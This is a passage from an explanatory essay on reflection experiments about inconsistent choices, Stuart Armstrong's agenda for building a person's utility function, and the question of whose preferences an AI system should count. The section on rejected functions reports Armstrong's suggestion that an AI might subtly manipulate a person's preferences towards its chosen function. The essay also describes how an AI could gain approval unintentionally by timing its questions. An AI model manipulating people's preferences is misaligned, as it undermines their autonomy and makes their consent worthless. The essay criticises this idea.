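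In one version, a student could take a safe $100,000 a year or choose a riskier investment with an even chance of doing well or badly by the time she was 50. If it did well, she could then lock in $150,000 or take an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it did badly, she could lock in $72,000 or take an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

The researchers presented these plans in seven formats. For example, a plan to gamble at 50 whatever happened could appear as two stages of even chances, or as an equivalent single list with a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. When students compared this plan with a plan to gamble only if the first investment did badly, 25% chose one of the two plans in the two-stage format, but 43% chose that same plan in the single-list format.

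Independence is hard to explain to someone who has not studied economics, so the researchers divided it into six simpler principles, each of which requires a person to make the same choice in two formats. They also looked for *intransitivities*, in which a student's choices form a cycle, like the stamp collector's.

After a student had made all her choices, the researchers used a computer to show her the pairs of choices that conflicted and ask whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the choices should be the same. She could change either choice, switch both or leave them alone. If her choices formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, she could rank the options or tick a box to refuse. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole procedure.

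When shown their conflicting pairs, these 237 students made 46.0% of them consistent. They changed only 1.9% of the already consistent pairs that the computer showed them as a control. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and intransitivities from 38.1% to 5.3%.

| Principle | First choices | End of first session | Start of second session | End of second session |
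|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles together | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Choose the same from a two-stage gamble as from a single list | 26.1% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| Choose the same at 50 whether or not the plan includes the choice at 35 | 13.9% | 17.2% | 11.8% | 14.2% |

Some of the inconsistency came back between the sessions, so the students seem to have retained only part of what they had accepted the first time.

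Reflection did not reduce violations of the principle about choices at 50, though most choices satisfied it throughout. Suppose a student is deciding whether to lock in $150,000 at 50 or gamble. Under the principle, her choice should not depend on whether she is also deciding to give up the safe $100,000 at 35. The researchers suspected that students were comparing the later gambles with the safe amount they had given up. Their simple model of this predicted that giving it up would make students bolder, but about as many choices became more cautious as became bolder. Nobody has a good explanation yet, and some of these students may have had a reason that the theory leaves out.

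### Guessing what the experimenter wants

When a researcher shows someone two conflicting choices and asks whether they should be the same, the person can easily guess which answer would please the researcher. Psychologists call this influence an *experimenter demand effect*. It is a serious problem here because a student who revises a choice to be agreeable looks exactly like one who has recognised a mistake.

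The 1.9% figure shows that students did not change their answers just because somebody asked about them. But it can't rule out a demand effect, since a student who wanted to please the researchers by being consistent would have left the consistent pairs alone. Students rarely said they had chosen what they thought the researchers wanted, and they gave this reason slightly more often when they kept an inconsistency than when they removed one. This is weak evidence against a demand effect, since people may not notice such an influence or may not want to admit it.

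Benjamin and colleagues point out two flaws in their own design. The computer told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere, which hints at an error. It also used the same letters for equivalent options in different formats, so students could have matched the letters without thinking about the gambles. They suggest that future experiments ask people whether they want to change a revised choice back. This would be a good test because an agreeable participant would then have a reason to undo the correction.

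Researchers can weaken the hint by asking people to choose again without mentioning any conflict. People's choices then usually move closer to expected utility theory, but many inconsistencies remain. In one experiment, an index of consistency with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.676 to 0.761. But this method has the opposite fault, because people can't correct inconsistencies they haven't noticed. The amount of correction people would freely accept is probably between the two results.

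A demand effect can't easily explain why students kept violating the principle about choices at 50, because any pressure they felt was towards consistency.

### Choosing the rule first

In the retirement experiment, nobody asked the students what they thought of the principles themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked this first, by letting participants select rules that could determine their choices between lotteries, with real money at stake. The participants then made their own choices. When a choice conflicted with a rule they had selected, they could change the choice, drop the rule or leave the conflict as it was.

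According to figures Benjamin and his colleagues give from a 2020 draft of the study, participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and opposite rules only about 10% of the time. When a choice conflicted with a selected rule, they changed the choice and kept the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule and kept the choice in 13%, changed both in 3% and left the conflict in 37%. For independence, however, they changed the choice and kept the rule only 34% of the time.

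The results support a weaker claim than the researchers first made. In an earlier draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. In the published abstract, they claim only that "many individuals" want to follow the rules and revise their choices to fit them.

Presenting the rule first may also give it an advantage, because a simple rule is attractive when nothing reminds people why they might want to break it. The woman might agree that she should order the same snack at any hour, and remember only at four o'clock why she doesn't. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts the study with experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, whose participants often kept choices that violated a rule and considered them reasonable in the circumstances. What people endorse seems to depend partly on whether they think about the rule or the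 case first, much as what the woman wanted depended on the order of her arguments.

### Whether the revised preference was there before

When the Cornell students removed an inconsistency, the researchers asked them why. In 45.7% of cases, the students said they had made a mistake when they first chose. In another 38.4%, they selected the answer "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want."

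Benjamin and colleagues count students as endorsing the principle whether they said their first choice was a mistake or said they had changed their minds. That is fair, because someone who changes her mind and then chooses consistently has accepted the correction. They also read a change of mind as a sign that students had come to understand their preferences better. This is more doubtful, because taken literally, these students reported a new preference. Even the students who reported a mistake may, like Savage, have been describing how the first choice looked to them afterwards.

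If reflection uncovers a preference that was already there, people should arrive at the same one each time. The researchers tested this by comparing two sessions held a month apart. Among students who faced the same amounts of money both times, 72.5% of first choices agreed across the sessions, as did 77.7% of final choices. This is a small movement towards a stable preference. The students had removed well over half of their inconsistencies within a session, yet more than a fifth of their final choices still differed between sessions. These results also cover only one method of reflection.

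The researchers also found no sign that students tended to revise towards the choices they had made in simpler formats. One would expect that tendency if complicated formats had been hiding the students' real preferences.

Students who refused to rank a circle of options gave another hint that some preferences were missing. In 45.6% of cases they said they didn't know what they preferred, and in only 15.0% they said the options were equally good. Some may have been tired, but others may have had no ranking to report.

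The revised choices can still be used in a constructed utility function, since the students considered and accepted them. It would be more of a concern if they went back to their old habits with real money, but nobody has yet tracked participants' decisions outside the experiments to find out.

### Three tests for a mistake

Asking people to reconsider every choice takes hours. Economists would like a quicker way to identify mistakes, so they can decide which choices to leave out when they judge a person's welfare. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods in experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. It calls a choice *improvable* if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently.

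In a typical problem, participants chose between a sure amount and an even chance of $30 or nothing. The sure amount was either $16 or $14, a dollar more or less than the gamble's average payoff. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the sure amount half the time, but participants took it about three quarters of the time. Standard theory has trouble explaining such *small-stakes risk aversion*, because a few dollars make almost no difference to a person's wealth. The three methods led to different conclusions about it.

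| Method | What researchers look for | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization assessment | Errors when people fill in a table of the chances and prizes | People took the sure amount 75% of the time when their tables were correct, and 67% when they weren't | Misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution |
| Decision confidence | Confidence below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 | People took the safer option 43% of the time when confidence was low, and 78% otherwise | Taking the gamble is the mistake |
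| Pattern matching | The same pattern in similar problems that involve only arithmetic | People took the simpler option 64% of the time, when the right answer was 50% | Avoiding the gamble is the mistake |

The table method is the most cautious of the three, but it misses a lot. In the arithmetic problems, which had right answers, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly.

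Bernheim and colleagues wanted to find out whether low confidence in a choice is a sign that the person suspects a mistake. They explained eight possible reasons for doubt to 600 new participants and asked them to rate how much each one applied to their own choices. Four of the reasons implied that the person thought she could have chosen better, for example because she had misunderstood the options or relied on a mental shortcut. The other four did not imply this; for example, she might have found the options almost equally good or been unsure how she would feel about the result.

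Participants gave their highest rating to a reason that implied a possible mistake for only 22% of the risky choices, and to a reason that didn't for 87% (the figures overlap because participants could rate several reasons equally highly). The most common top reason, given for half of the choices, was that the chosen option was risky. Someone who takes the gamble knows she may end up with nothing, so she says she is not confident even if she would make the same choice again. This probably explains why the confidence method made gambling look like the mistake. When the researchers repeated the experiment and asked more precisely about the best decision given the person's preferences, the share of choices with a top reason that implied a mistake rose only to 38%.

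The woman could be unsure about next week's cake in the same way. She may not know how hungry she will be, or she may like both snacks about equally. She hasn't said she made a mistake, so a caterer would be wrong to treat her doubt as an admission of one.

Pattern matching failed for a different reason. In the arithmetic problems, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, and participants only had to work out how much. But many thought they were facing a lottery. When the researchers displayed a prominent reminder that there was no risk, participants took the simpler option 56% of the time, much closer to the right answer. With real lotteries, they remained as cautious as before. So participants made the arithmetic errors largely because they mistook the problems for gambles, and those errors are little evidence of whether caution in a real gamble is a mistake.

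These methods have not shown small-stakes risk aversion to be an error, but that doesn't prove it is a genuine preference. Bernheim and his colleagues also doubt that any evidence could show that someone has the wrong goals if she accepts all the facts about the consequences.

### From pension plans to moral questions

The Cornell students were about 21 and imagining life after 65, so reflection can evidently help people with choices they have never faced. But their choices were about money, with exact amounts and simple odds. Anyone who wants a utility function to guide a society will also need people's preferences about futures that differ in who exists, how they live and what they value.

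The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between a safe and a risky way to save lives. People choose differently depending on whether researchers describe the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. When two studies presented both descriptions together, the share of people who took the risky option was between the shares for each description alone. People may have weighed both descriptions, or some may have followed one and some the other. Asking people to write down their reasons removed the difference in choices between the two descriptions in one study, but only reduced it in each of three later experiments.

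In these problems, everyone can see that the two descriptions fit the same facts, because a person who isn't saved is lost. But moral disagreements are often about whether two cases are the same. When the students kept an inconsistency, their most common explanation was that the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Someone who would let one person die to save five, but would not kill one to save five, would probably give the same explanation, and with more conviction than a student comparing pension plans.

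People may also be less willing to give up a moral judgement than a choice of gamble. Suppose someone compares a small population of very happy people with a slightly larger and slightly less happy one, and continues until she reaches an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Like the coffee drinker with a thousand cups, she might judge each population no worse than the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. Students whose preferences went in a circle like this usually agreed to rank the options. She might too, or she might decide that the mistake was requiring a ranking. A fair procedure would have to let her give up either the rule or one of her judgements, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with lotteries.

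## Building one person's utility function from conflicting preferences

The Cornell students saw only a few of their conflicts and still left some of them unresolved. A machine that acts for someone would encounter far more conflicts than she could review. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda on how to build a utility function for her anyway, probably the fullest proposal for construction so far. He would have an AI system collect a person's many small preferences, combine them by stated rules, and let her opinions about her own preferences change the result.

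In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the host quotes Armstrong as giving the approach a 10% chance of working and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong starts with *partial preferences*, which compare situations that differ in one respect within a person's own mental model. Someone who would like to take a friend to the cinema is thinking about the film, herself and the friend, and almost everything else could change without affecting her preference. Likewise, the woman at the office may prefer the cake when she pictures two snacks that differ only in taste, and the fruit when she pictures two that differ only in their effect on her health. She can hold both preferences at once, so nobody has to decide which is the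 real one.

Armstrong showed that any goal fits any behaviour. He gets around this result by looking at how people model the world instead of what they do. A person may lie about what she wants, but she usually knows that her words differ from what she is thinking.

At any moment she has only a few such models in mind. For the rest, the system has to ask her or predict what she would answer. But a question can create a preference she didn't have before. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an earlier version of the proposal, Armstrong imagines someone who has no opinion about liposuction. If she hears a description that begins "lazy people can cheat by", she will be against it, and if it begins "efficient people can optimise by", she will be in favour.

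Armstrong therefore relies on *one-step hypotheticals*, which are short questions, such as "Would you like fruit next Tuesday?", about situations that a person can imagine without a long story that might sway her. This rules out questions that come with an hour's lecture on nutrition. He also excludes what she would want after a thousand years of reflection, unless she already wants her preferences to follow that reflection. He gives less weight to her answers about very strange situations, even when she is sure of them, because her concepts may not fit those situations.

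Even when the questions are short, the time of day can affect the answers. Suppose the woman's morning answers give taste a weight of 3 and health a weight of 6, and her afternoon answers give them 7 and 2. A system that asks equally often at both times and averages the answers will give taste 5 and health 4. If it asks three times as often in the morning, taste gets 4 and health 5. Armstrong sees a similar difficulty in choosing how long a period to average over. A short period gives momentary urges too much influence, while a long one leaves more time for her preferences to drift or for somebody to manipulate them.

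### Generalise, normalise, weight and add

A preference about next Tuesday's cake doesn't help with any other decision, so the system groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to all outcomes. One resulting function ranks all outcomes by taste alone and another by health alone.

Since the zero and the unit of a utility function are free choices, the system has to *normalise* these functions, or put them on a common scale, before it can add them. In 2019 Armstrong was using *mean-max* normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome 1 and the average outcome 0. If fruit and cake are the only outcomes, cake scores 1 for taste and −1 for health, and fruit scores the reverse. With weights of 5 for taste and 4 for health:

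U(cake) = 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

U(fruit) = 5 × (−1) + 4 × 1 = −1

So the woman gets cake. With the weights from the mostly-morning questions, 4 and 5, she would get fruit. But suppose the caterer adds a second cake, exactly as tasty and as unhealthy as the first. The average snack is now tastier and less healthy, so fruit scores −2 for taste, while each cake scores only −0.5 for health. With the same weights of 4 and 5, each cake now totals 1.5 and fruit totals −3, so she would get cake, although nothing about her or the fruit has changed.

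Armstrong would average over all possible outcomes, a set that nobody can enlarge by offering more options, but somebody would have to decide how to count them. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no normalisation with all the formal properties he wanted, but that several seemed acceptable.

Another approach is to ask the woman how much taste she would trade for a given gain in health. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong asks the AI to find a general formula for such trade-offs, one that smooths out noise but stays within limits set by the person's meta-preferences. This seems better than a formula that ignores what she would trade. But her exchange rate differs between ten o'clock and four, and a system that smooths out the difference assumes it is noise.

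Some pairs of values may have no exchange rate between them. Peter Eckersley argues against giving a very capable AI a utility function at all, because some objectives cannot be reduced to one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a similar objection about incommensurable values.

Armstrong expects compromises to appear naturally once the system adds the weighted preferences, since people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play aggressive online games. But adding doesn't guarantee a compromise. If every cake in a week of five deliveries adds the same amount of taste and takes away the same amount of health, weights of 5 for taste and 4 for health give the woman five cakes. She gets a mixture only if each extra cake, or each extra piece of fruit, adds less than the one before.

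Armstrong uses a different default for *identity preferences*, which concern the kind of person someone wants to be. He thinks they are more fragile, so he combines them using a *smooth minimum*, which depends mostly on whichever preference is least satisfied. If the woman wants to be disciplined and also to be someone who enjoys life, and fruit serves the first aim and cake the second, an ordinary minimum would give her two cakes and three pieces of fruit, or the reverse. So her menu could depend on whether the system classifies her wish for fruit as a preference about her health or about her character.

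### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong doesn't rank long-term preferences above short-term ones by default. In the interview he mentions almost the same conflict as the woman's, between wanting to be thin and wanting a piece of cake right now. But people often have *meta-preferences*, preferences about which preferences to have or how much weight to give them, and these often favour the long term. He wants the system to adjust the weights accordingly.

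Suppose the woman wants to be moved less by appetite, and the system's designers decide to reflect this wish by multiplying the weight of taste by 0.7. Taste falls from 5 to 3.5, which brings cake's total to −0.5. Fruit totals 0.5, so the system gives her fruit.

She never mentioned the number 0.7, though. She said only that she wanted appetite to matter less, and many rules would respect that:

| Effect of her wish to be moved less by appetite | Weight of taste | Weight of health | Snack |
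|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | Cake |
| Multiply taste by 0.9 | 4.5 | 4 | Cake |
| Multiply taste by 0.8 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Multiply taste by 0.7 | 3.5 | 4 | Fruit |
| Subtract 0.3 from taste | 4.7 | 4 | Cake |

The last two rows could describe the same wish, with a strength of 0.3. The designers take away 30% of the weight in one case and 0.3 points in the other. In his own sketches, Armstrong adds and subtracts, and he doesn't let a weight fall below zero. That limit makes sense because not wanting a preference is different from wanting its opposite. However much the woman wants to ignore her appetite, she doesn't want her food to taste bad.

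People also have opinions about their meta-preferences. She may think she is too strict with herself and want her resolutions to have half as much influence. The 30% reduction then becomes 15%, taste gets 4.25, and she prefers cake again. Armstrong handles these layers by ordering meta-preferences so that each refers only to those below it. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a calculation that tries every possible order and averages the results. Nobody then has to pick an order, though averaging is also a choice. He has no settled answer for preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish that all simple meta-preferences should count for less.

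*Full toy model for preference learning* tests the whole procedure on an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot wants each object in the right bin and dislikes seeing anything move along the belt. It has no preference between eggs on the belt and eggs elsewhere, so the procedure fills the gap by giving both groups the same average value. As a result, an egg gets a positive score for being on some parts of the belt, which makes no sense.

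Armstrong then gives the robot a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. Because the preferences about the belt have small weights, this removes them and the silly scores they produced. The repair depends on the meta-preference he supplied, so a person with a similar gap and no opinion about it would keep the silly scores.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a reply to the agenda, expresses doubt that meta-preferences are good enough for this job, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous to follow. The woman might tell herself at the mirror that she should never give in to appetite. A system that took her literally would give taste no weight and feed her only the healthiest food for the rest of her life.

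### Why a utility function, and why only an adequate one

Armstrong knows that people don't have utility functions, but he wants to build one for a person mainly because utility functions are stable. Someone whose preferences go in a circle, like the stamp collector's, may notice and stop trading, but what she ends up with depends on the order of the offers. He expects people to face more pressure towards consistency as they become better able to change their own minds, and he cites investment bankers who have already turned themselves into something close to maximisers of expected money. He would rather choose a good utility function at the start than end up with one through a series of accidents. Utility functions are also *portable*, meaning that they are easier than other kinds of goal to transfer to a new agent or situation.

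Armstrong's argument from stability is a good reason to write the woman's preferences down explicitly, but not to simplify them. He says that a utility function can represent almost any preferences, including ones that depend on the order in which a person meets things. A perfectly stable function could therefore leave her snack orders exactly as they are.

He doesn't want to simplify them much either. He thinks people have tried to resolve human values too elegantly. Some produce complete theories, such as the view that only pleasure matters, which ignore most of what people care about. Others analyse one tiny problem very thoroughly. He aims for an *adequate* function, which must not lead to disaster by the person's current values. Each of her strong values must also strongly influence the function, unless her other values strongly conflict with that value.

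This is also why he distrusts procedures that end when a person's preferences and meta-preferences all agree. Someone with no preferences would pass that test immediately. In one of his thought experiments, an idealised Armstrong wants to be more compassionate. He extends his compassion step by step until he values insects as much as people, and then rocks as much as people. Finally he gets rid of the people because they damage mountains. He approves of every step, but the original Armstrong would be appalled.

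Adequacy is also Armstrong's best defence against the charge of arbitrariness. He considers a person who is undecided between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness. A machine might weight the two theories at 50% each, or at 45% and 55%, and the resulting futures could be very different. But the person was never split exactly 50-50, so if she would accept one mixture, she should accept the other. Similarly, in the snack order, the choice between 0.7 and 0.9 decides what the woman eats, but she likes both snacks and is unlikely to consider either a disaster.

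The defence is weaker when she cares a lot about the difference. If the same small change in a weight decided whether she left her job to open a bakery, she would want to know why the designers chose 0.7. Armstrong could reply that a method has failed if a small change to it leads to disaster. But designers can apply that test only if they know what counts as a disaster for her, and he admits that this part needs more work.

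### Why Armstrong does not wait for a discovery

Armstrong's main argument for construction is practical. Some moral theories hold that there is a correct utility function to be discovered, but he says none of them gives an effective method for finding it. He considers it very dangerous to treat the work as discovery without such a method. Designers who believe their system is finding the truth may dismiss the person's objections as errors, while designers who know they chose the multiplier have a reason to listen to them.

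He also thinks construction exposes the choices any method has to make. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a summary from November 2019, he grants that every way of dealing with contradictory preferences will be contentious, and says somebody should write one out so that others can criticise and improve it. Exposing the choices is an advantage because anyone can argue about the 0.7 in the table above, which would be much harder if a system reported only that the woman really prefers fruit.

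However, the lack of a method doesn't show that there is nothing to find. Wei Dai worried about what would happen if moral realism were true. Suppose the right thing to do is to maximise total pleasure, and people's constructed functions leave only a small share of the universe's resources for it. The outcome would be terrible by the true standard, even if everyone had accepted their function. Armstrong replied that he would defer to a specific moral theory if somebody gave compelling reasons for it. Strong evidence for such a theory could also change the constructed functions indirectly, because people would hear about it and might change their preferences. Wei Dai was less hopeful, since many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences and might not respond to the evidence.

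Armstrong is right that nobody can program a machine to follow a theory that has no method. But Wei Dai's worry is a strong reason to keep any constructed function open to revision, in case people learn something important later. This conflicts with the original reason for wanting a utility function, which was to stop preferences from changing. Armstrong regards moral growth as one of the larger gaps in his proposal. He wants people to be able to keep improving, but he has no definition that distinguishes improvement from random drift.

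### Whether any actual preferences remain

One reader of the agenda thought that Armstrong should go further. The reader argued that a person is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under some simplified model of her. Once somebody has fixed the model and the procedure, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against, and can only try to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed that this was one reason he spoke of constructing the function instead of learning it.

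The reader then saw a public relations problem, because few people would welcome a project that begins by telling them they have no actual preferences. Armstrong suggested telling them instead that they have no *consistent* preferences, so the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

The distinction matters because the AI can misread each of the woman's conflicting preferences, but it would have nothing to get wrong if she had no preferences until somebody chose a model. Most of Armstrong's proposal requires that she already have conflicting preferences. When his interviewer suggested that there might be no definite answer to where in the brain a preference is, he disagreed and described a test. If researchers think that a pattern of activity represents hunger, they can check whether it predicts that the person will eat. If it appears only when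 the person is having sex, they have misread it.

There is still a good deal to discover, because whether the woman pictures the cake as tastier and how strongly she feels about it are facts about her mind. The rule for combining her partial preferences is not a fact about her mind, and neither is the decision to count those mental comparisons as what she wants, which Armstrong calls a normative assumption.

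That decision is open to question. She may imagine that a cupboard full of cake would make her happy, then get one and find that she is no happier. Armstrong handles simple cases of this by considering what she expects the goal to bring her. For example, someone who wants to be slim may really want to be healthy or admired, and the AI could predict whether being slim would bring her those things. But if her conscious picture of her goals is often a poor guide to what motivates or satisfies her, as some psychological theories hold, a function built from that picture will be a poor guide too. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* raises a related problem with the weights. People struggle to use one scale for things that differ enormously in value, and they don't notice the difficulty, so an AI that relied on their answers would need other evidence to correct them.

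A commenter on *Ultra-simplified research agenda* proposes working out a person's preferences under several theories of how minds work and keeping what the results have in common. If every plausible theory implied that the woman cares about her health, we could be fairly confident that she does, much as we could if all her ideal selves agreed.

### When a concept runs out

Armstrong's first draft assumed that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences to all possible outcomes. Wei Dai objected that he values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. People try to answer such questions through philosophy, and nobody knows how to teach a machine to do that well. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, and said that the problem belonged to an earlier stage, where the AI works out what a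 person's concepts refer to.

When a purple cube arrives on the toy robot's conveyor belt, the robot could ignore it, count it as partly red, or put it in a new bin between the other two. All these rules agree about every object the robot has seen so far. Similarly, if the woman prefers "natural" snacks, she probably associates the word with food that is healthy, traditional and clean to produce. Fruit from a laboratory might be healthy and clean but not traditional, and her past preferences may not determine whether it counts as natural.

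Armstrong's answer in 2019 was to be careful about entering situations so alien that familiar concepts break down, because he thinks large losses are more likely than large gains there. The future doesn't have to resemble the present, though. He regards the world of *Star Trek* as familiar in this sense, because its writers built it around decisions we already understand.

His later work concentrated on this difficulty. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another interview, covers how an AI should extend a concept beyond the cases in which it learned it, when this is possible, and whether there is only one way to do it. If several extensions are equally good, somebody has to choose between them, just as somebody had to choose 0.7.

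*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* suggests that Armstrong should have designed fewer parts of his method by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years telling computers which features to look for, then did much better with large models that learned the features themselves. Armstrong's answer to this kind of objection is that researchers in image recognition can check whether the computer was right. Researchers building a utility function have no correct one to compare theirs with, so they can't use more data to find out whether they simplified a person too much. He is surely right about the rules for combining preferences, but the objection is stronger for the earlier task of recognising partial preferences, where researchers can at least test some predictions.

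Another of Armstrong's critics compares two instructions that Alice might give an AI assistant. The first is to help where it can, avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and do nothing when in doubt. The second is to distil her preferences into a utility function and do whatever maximises it, however bizarre the situation. The first job seems manageable, while a mistake in the second could be disastrous. Armstrong replies that an assistant would already have to learn most of Alice's preferences to reliably avoid everything she would find catastrophic. But learning what most people would find unacceptable is easier than learning exactly how Alice weighs taste against health, so the cautious assistant could start work much sooner.

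### A cruel person gets a cruel function

Armstrong builds the function from a person's own preferences, so it will include her faults, except for factual mistakes. If she avoids a snack because she wrongly thinks it contains nuts, the AI should remove that preference or make it conditional on the snack containing nuts. But if she enjoys seeing a colleague go hungry and has no wish to change, her function will count his hunger as good.

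This is a problem for anyone who wants to give the function to a powerful machine, but an accurate account of her preferences seems to have to include her cruelty. If she hoped to become kinder, as Fred hopes to stop hating, that meta-preference could reduce the weight given to her cruelty. But neither Armstrong's method nor Yudkowsky's helps when a person is content to be cruel.

*Combining individual preference utility functions* and similar proposals add up the utility functions of different people. Armstrong would deal with cruelty at that stage, by removing preferences for harming others before the addition. He admits that the boundary is unclear. Wanting to beat someone at chess is harmless, even though part of the pleasure is that the other player loses, but it is harmful to want to lower him slowly into boiling acid.

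### When she rejects the result

Armstrong expects most people to reject the function built for them. He told the Future of Life Institute that people would turn down or want to change any function an AI assigned to them, largely because an AI had assigned it, an attitude his earlier post calls "You're not the boss of me!" Constructing a function is meant to produce one the person can accept, so a rejected function would be a failure.

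Such a preference is hard to include in the function. If the woman wants her values to be anything other than what the AI calculates, no calculation can satisfy her. In that earlier post, Armstrong suggests that the AI may as well ignore the objection if a person would object equally to every function. If she would object more to some functions than to others, he suggests that the AI can try to keep her objections small.

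This may be the best a machine can do if it has to pick a function for her. But she may object to how she got the function rather than to what it contains. She might be furious to hear from a computer that she values health at 4 and taste at 3.5, yet happily choose those numbers herself after seeing what they would mean for next week's snacks. Armstrong mentions that people could be involved in the construction, for instance by giving them a first draft to refine with the AI. That seems much more promising, and it is a reason to prefer parts that people can understand. A reader of *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* points out that if a large model learned the woman's preferences in a form nobody could follow, she would find it harder to accept the result.

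More troublingly, Armstrong also suggested that if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. When a reader asked why, he explained that this would compensate for the person's rebellious impulses. The reader wondered why the AI shouldn't just let the person rebel and change the function, since she might learn from experience that being capricious didn't help. If she discovered the manipulation, she would probably trust the AI less and rebel more.

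The reader seems to be right for another reason too. If the AI can get the woman to accept any function, her acceptance is no better evidence that the function suits her than the approval of someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips.

An AI could manipulate her even if nobody intended it. Suppose it predicts that in a year she will care either only about taste or only about health, with equal probability. It sensibly gives the two equal weight, but she will disagree with that weighting either way. If her utility function also includes a wish to agree with the AI, the AI has a reason to push her towards caring about both equally. Armstrong describes a case like this in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. Elsewhere in the post, he proposes that an AI forecasting a person's values should consider only futures in which she develops them without undue influence. He says that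 it is vitally important to define those futures exactly, and that he doesn't yet have a definition.

Such a definition would have to cover influence that involves no lies. The caterer's system might learn that the woman accepts the fruit function at ten in the morning and rejects it at four in the afternoon. If it always asks at ten, it will get her approval without telling her anything false. She would be better protected if someone other than the system chose when to ask, and asked her again at four.

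## Whose preferences count

Even if Armstrong's method worked perfectly and gave everyone in the world a utility function they accepted, anyone using these functions to guide a government or an AI system would still have to decide whose to include. Suppose a caterer has to choose one snack for a whole office. A perfect record of everyone's preferences might show that the accountants want cake and the cleaners want fruit, but the caterer would still have to decide whether the cleaners, who work for an outside company, should have a say.

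A person has *standing* in a decision if her preferences count towards it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates standing from two other choices facing designers who want an AI system to follow society's values. They must also choose how to find out what each person values (*measurement*) and how to combine the results (*aggregation*). Inferring a person's rewards and purifying, extrapolating or synthesising her preferences are all forms of measurement, so none of them settles who has standing.

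Baum gives the example of a self-driving car. It can travel faster, which suits its occupants, or more slowly, which saves energy and suits almost everyone else. He cites Mersky and Samaras, who found that such a car's energy efficiency can vary by 13% depending on its programming. A car that learns from whoever sets its driving mode may learn the occupants' preferences perfectly and still ignore the people outside whose air it affects.

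Baum argues that designers can't avoid ethical choices by letting a system learn what society wants, because they must first decide whom it will learn from. He thinks this choice can matter more than whether designers consult society at all. For example, whether a car follows people's values or maximises welfare by a fixed formula, it may drive slowly if it counts future generations and fast if it doesn't.

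### The candidates

| Who has standing | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| The owner or user | She paid for the system or asked for its help | Its effects can fall on people who never agreed to them |
| Citizens | They already share laws, courts and elections | Foreigners bear some of the effects, and many permanent residents can't vote |
| Everyone affected | People should have a say in what shapes their lives | A large decision may affect almost everyone, and some far more than others |
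| All living humans | The boundary is simple and favours no country or company | It leaves out everyone born later, and every animal |
| Children | About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and they will live with the results for longest | Young children can't judge complicated questions, and their parents usually look after them |
| Future people | They may vastly outnumber the living | Nobody can ask them what they want |
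| Animals | Many of them can suffer | Nobody knows what they would want from a government or an AI system |
| Digital minds | If they can suffer or reason as people do, excluding them seems arbitrary | Anyone who can copy them can multiply their votes |

Counting only the user's preferences is reasonable for a system that orders one person's snacks, but not for one that runs a power grid. The more a system affects people who don't use it, the harder it is to justify ignoring their preferences.

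Future people may need standing of their own even though people alive today care about them. Parents usually care about their children, but Baum notes that people typically value future generations less than the present one. Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, so this attitude could affect an enormous number of lives. But if everyone who will ever live had an equal say, people alive today would have almost no influence.

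Standing need not mean an equal say, though. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people have a right to take part because their interests are at stake, it is not obvious that their rights should be equal. Someone who eats the office snack every day has more at stake than someone who visits once a year. How to weight them is a question about aggregation, but designers may find it easier to include a very large group if they can limit its weight.

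### Who votes on who votes

The office could try to settle the matter by a vote. Suppose it has 10 permanent employees and 15 agency workers, and the proposal is to let the agency workers help choose the snack. Eight permanent employees oppose it and two support it, while all the agency workers support it. The proposal fails if only permanent employees vote, but passes by 17 to 8 if everyone does. In each case the majority favours the electorate that voted, much as the woman's morning and afternoon selves each approved of themselves.

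Political theorists call the question of whose preferences count the *boundary problem*. Arrhenius (2004) observes in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that every idea of democracy refers to a people who govern themselves, yet the classic works contain surprisingly little about who belongs to that people. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) mentions the conflict in Northern Ireland, where it was unclear whose approval a democratic settlement needed. In 1998, voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement in separate referendums, while voters in Great Britain had no referendum.

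Theorists have mainly proposed three principles for drawing the boundary, which Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, defines as follows:

- The *all-affected principle* gives a say to all and only those whom a decision affects.
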